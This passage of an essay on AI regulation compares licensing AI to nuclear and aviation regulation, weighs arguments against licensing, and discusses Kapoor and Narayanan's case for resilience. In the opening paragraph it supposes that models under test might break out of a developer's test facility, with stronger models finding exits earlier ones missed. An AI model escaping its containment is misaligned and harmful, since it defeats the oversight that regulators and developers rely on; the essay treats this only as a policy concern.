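The NRC can approve a site for a reactor before anyone has chosen the reactor's design, and the permit lasts 10 to 20 years. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's test facility once, after independent experts had tried to break out of it, and then let the developer test new models there without a separate licence for each one. The regulator would need to inspect the facility regularly, because a stronger model might find a way out that an earlier one had missed. Approving facilities would avoid a long wait for each model and rely on ordinary security engineering, which inspectors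 understand much better than they understand models.

#### The case against licensing

A nuclear reactor is expensive, enormous and hard to hide, whereas a model's weights are a computer file. A licence can bind the company that trains a model, but if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without permission. Licensing would therefore have to apply before publication, and it would work poorly if other countries lacked similar rules.

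An airliner also has one main use, while a single AI model can write a poem, rank job applicants or look for flaws in a bank's software. A regulator can't examine every use in advance. It could license only the most dangerous abilities or types of access, but the same agent may be harmless with access to a calendar and dangerous with an administrator's password.

A more basic problem is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. The FAA can ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because engineers broadly agree on what a failure is and how to estimate its probability. Without such a measure, an AI regulator might approve models because the paperwork was complete, or refuse them because officials were nervous. This objection is much weaker for a test facility, since inspectors can check whether it has an open connection to the internet.

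Licensing could also entrench the largest developers, which can afford lawyers, auditors and delays. Some critics were suspicious of OpenAI's support for a licence in 2023 for this reason. A high threshold would spare small companies, but it might discourage them from building anything large enough to compete.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that governments will struggle to limit who can build powerful AI as the cost of building it falls. They say that trying to impose such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly prepared if the limits failed. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening the computer systems attackers might target.

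The argument for resilience over permission is persuasive for models that anyone can download, because the owners of the systems those models target may be the only ones able to stop them. It is less persuasive for tests inside a large company, where a regulator knows whom to inspect. Nuclear regulation combines permission with resilience, since the NRC reviews a plant's emergency plans before licensing it.
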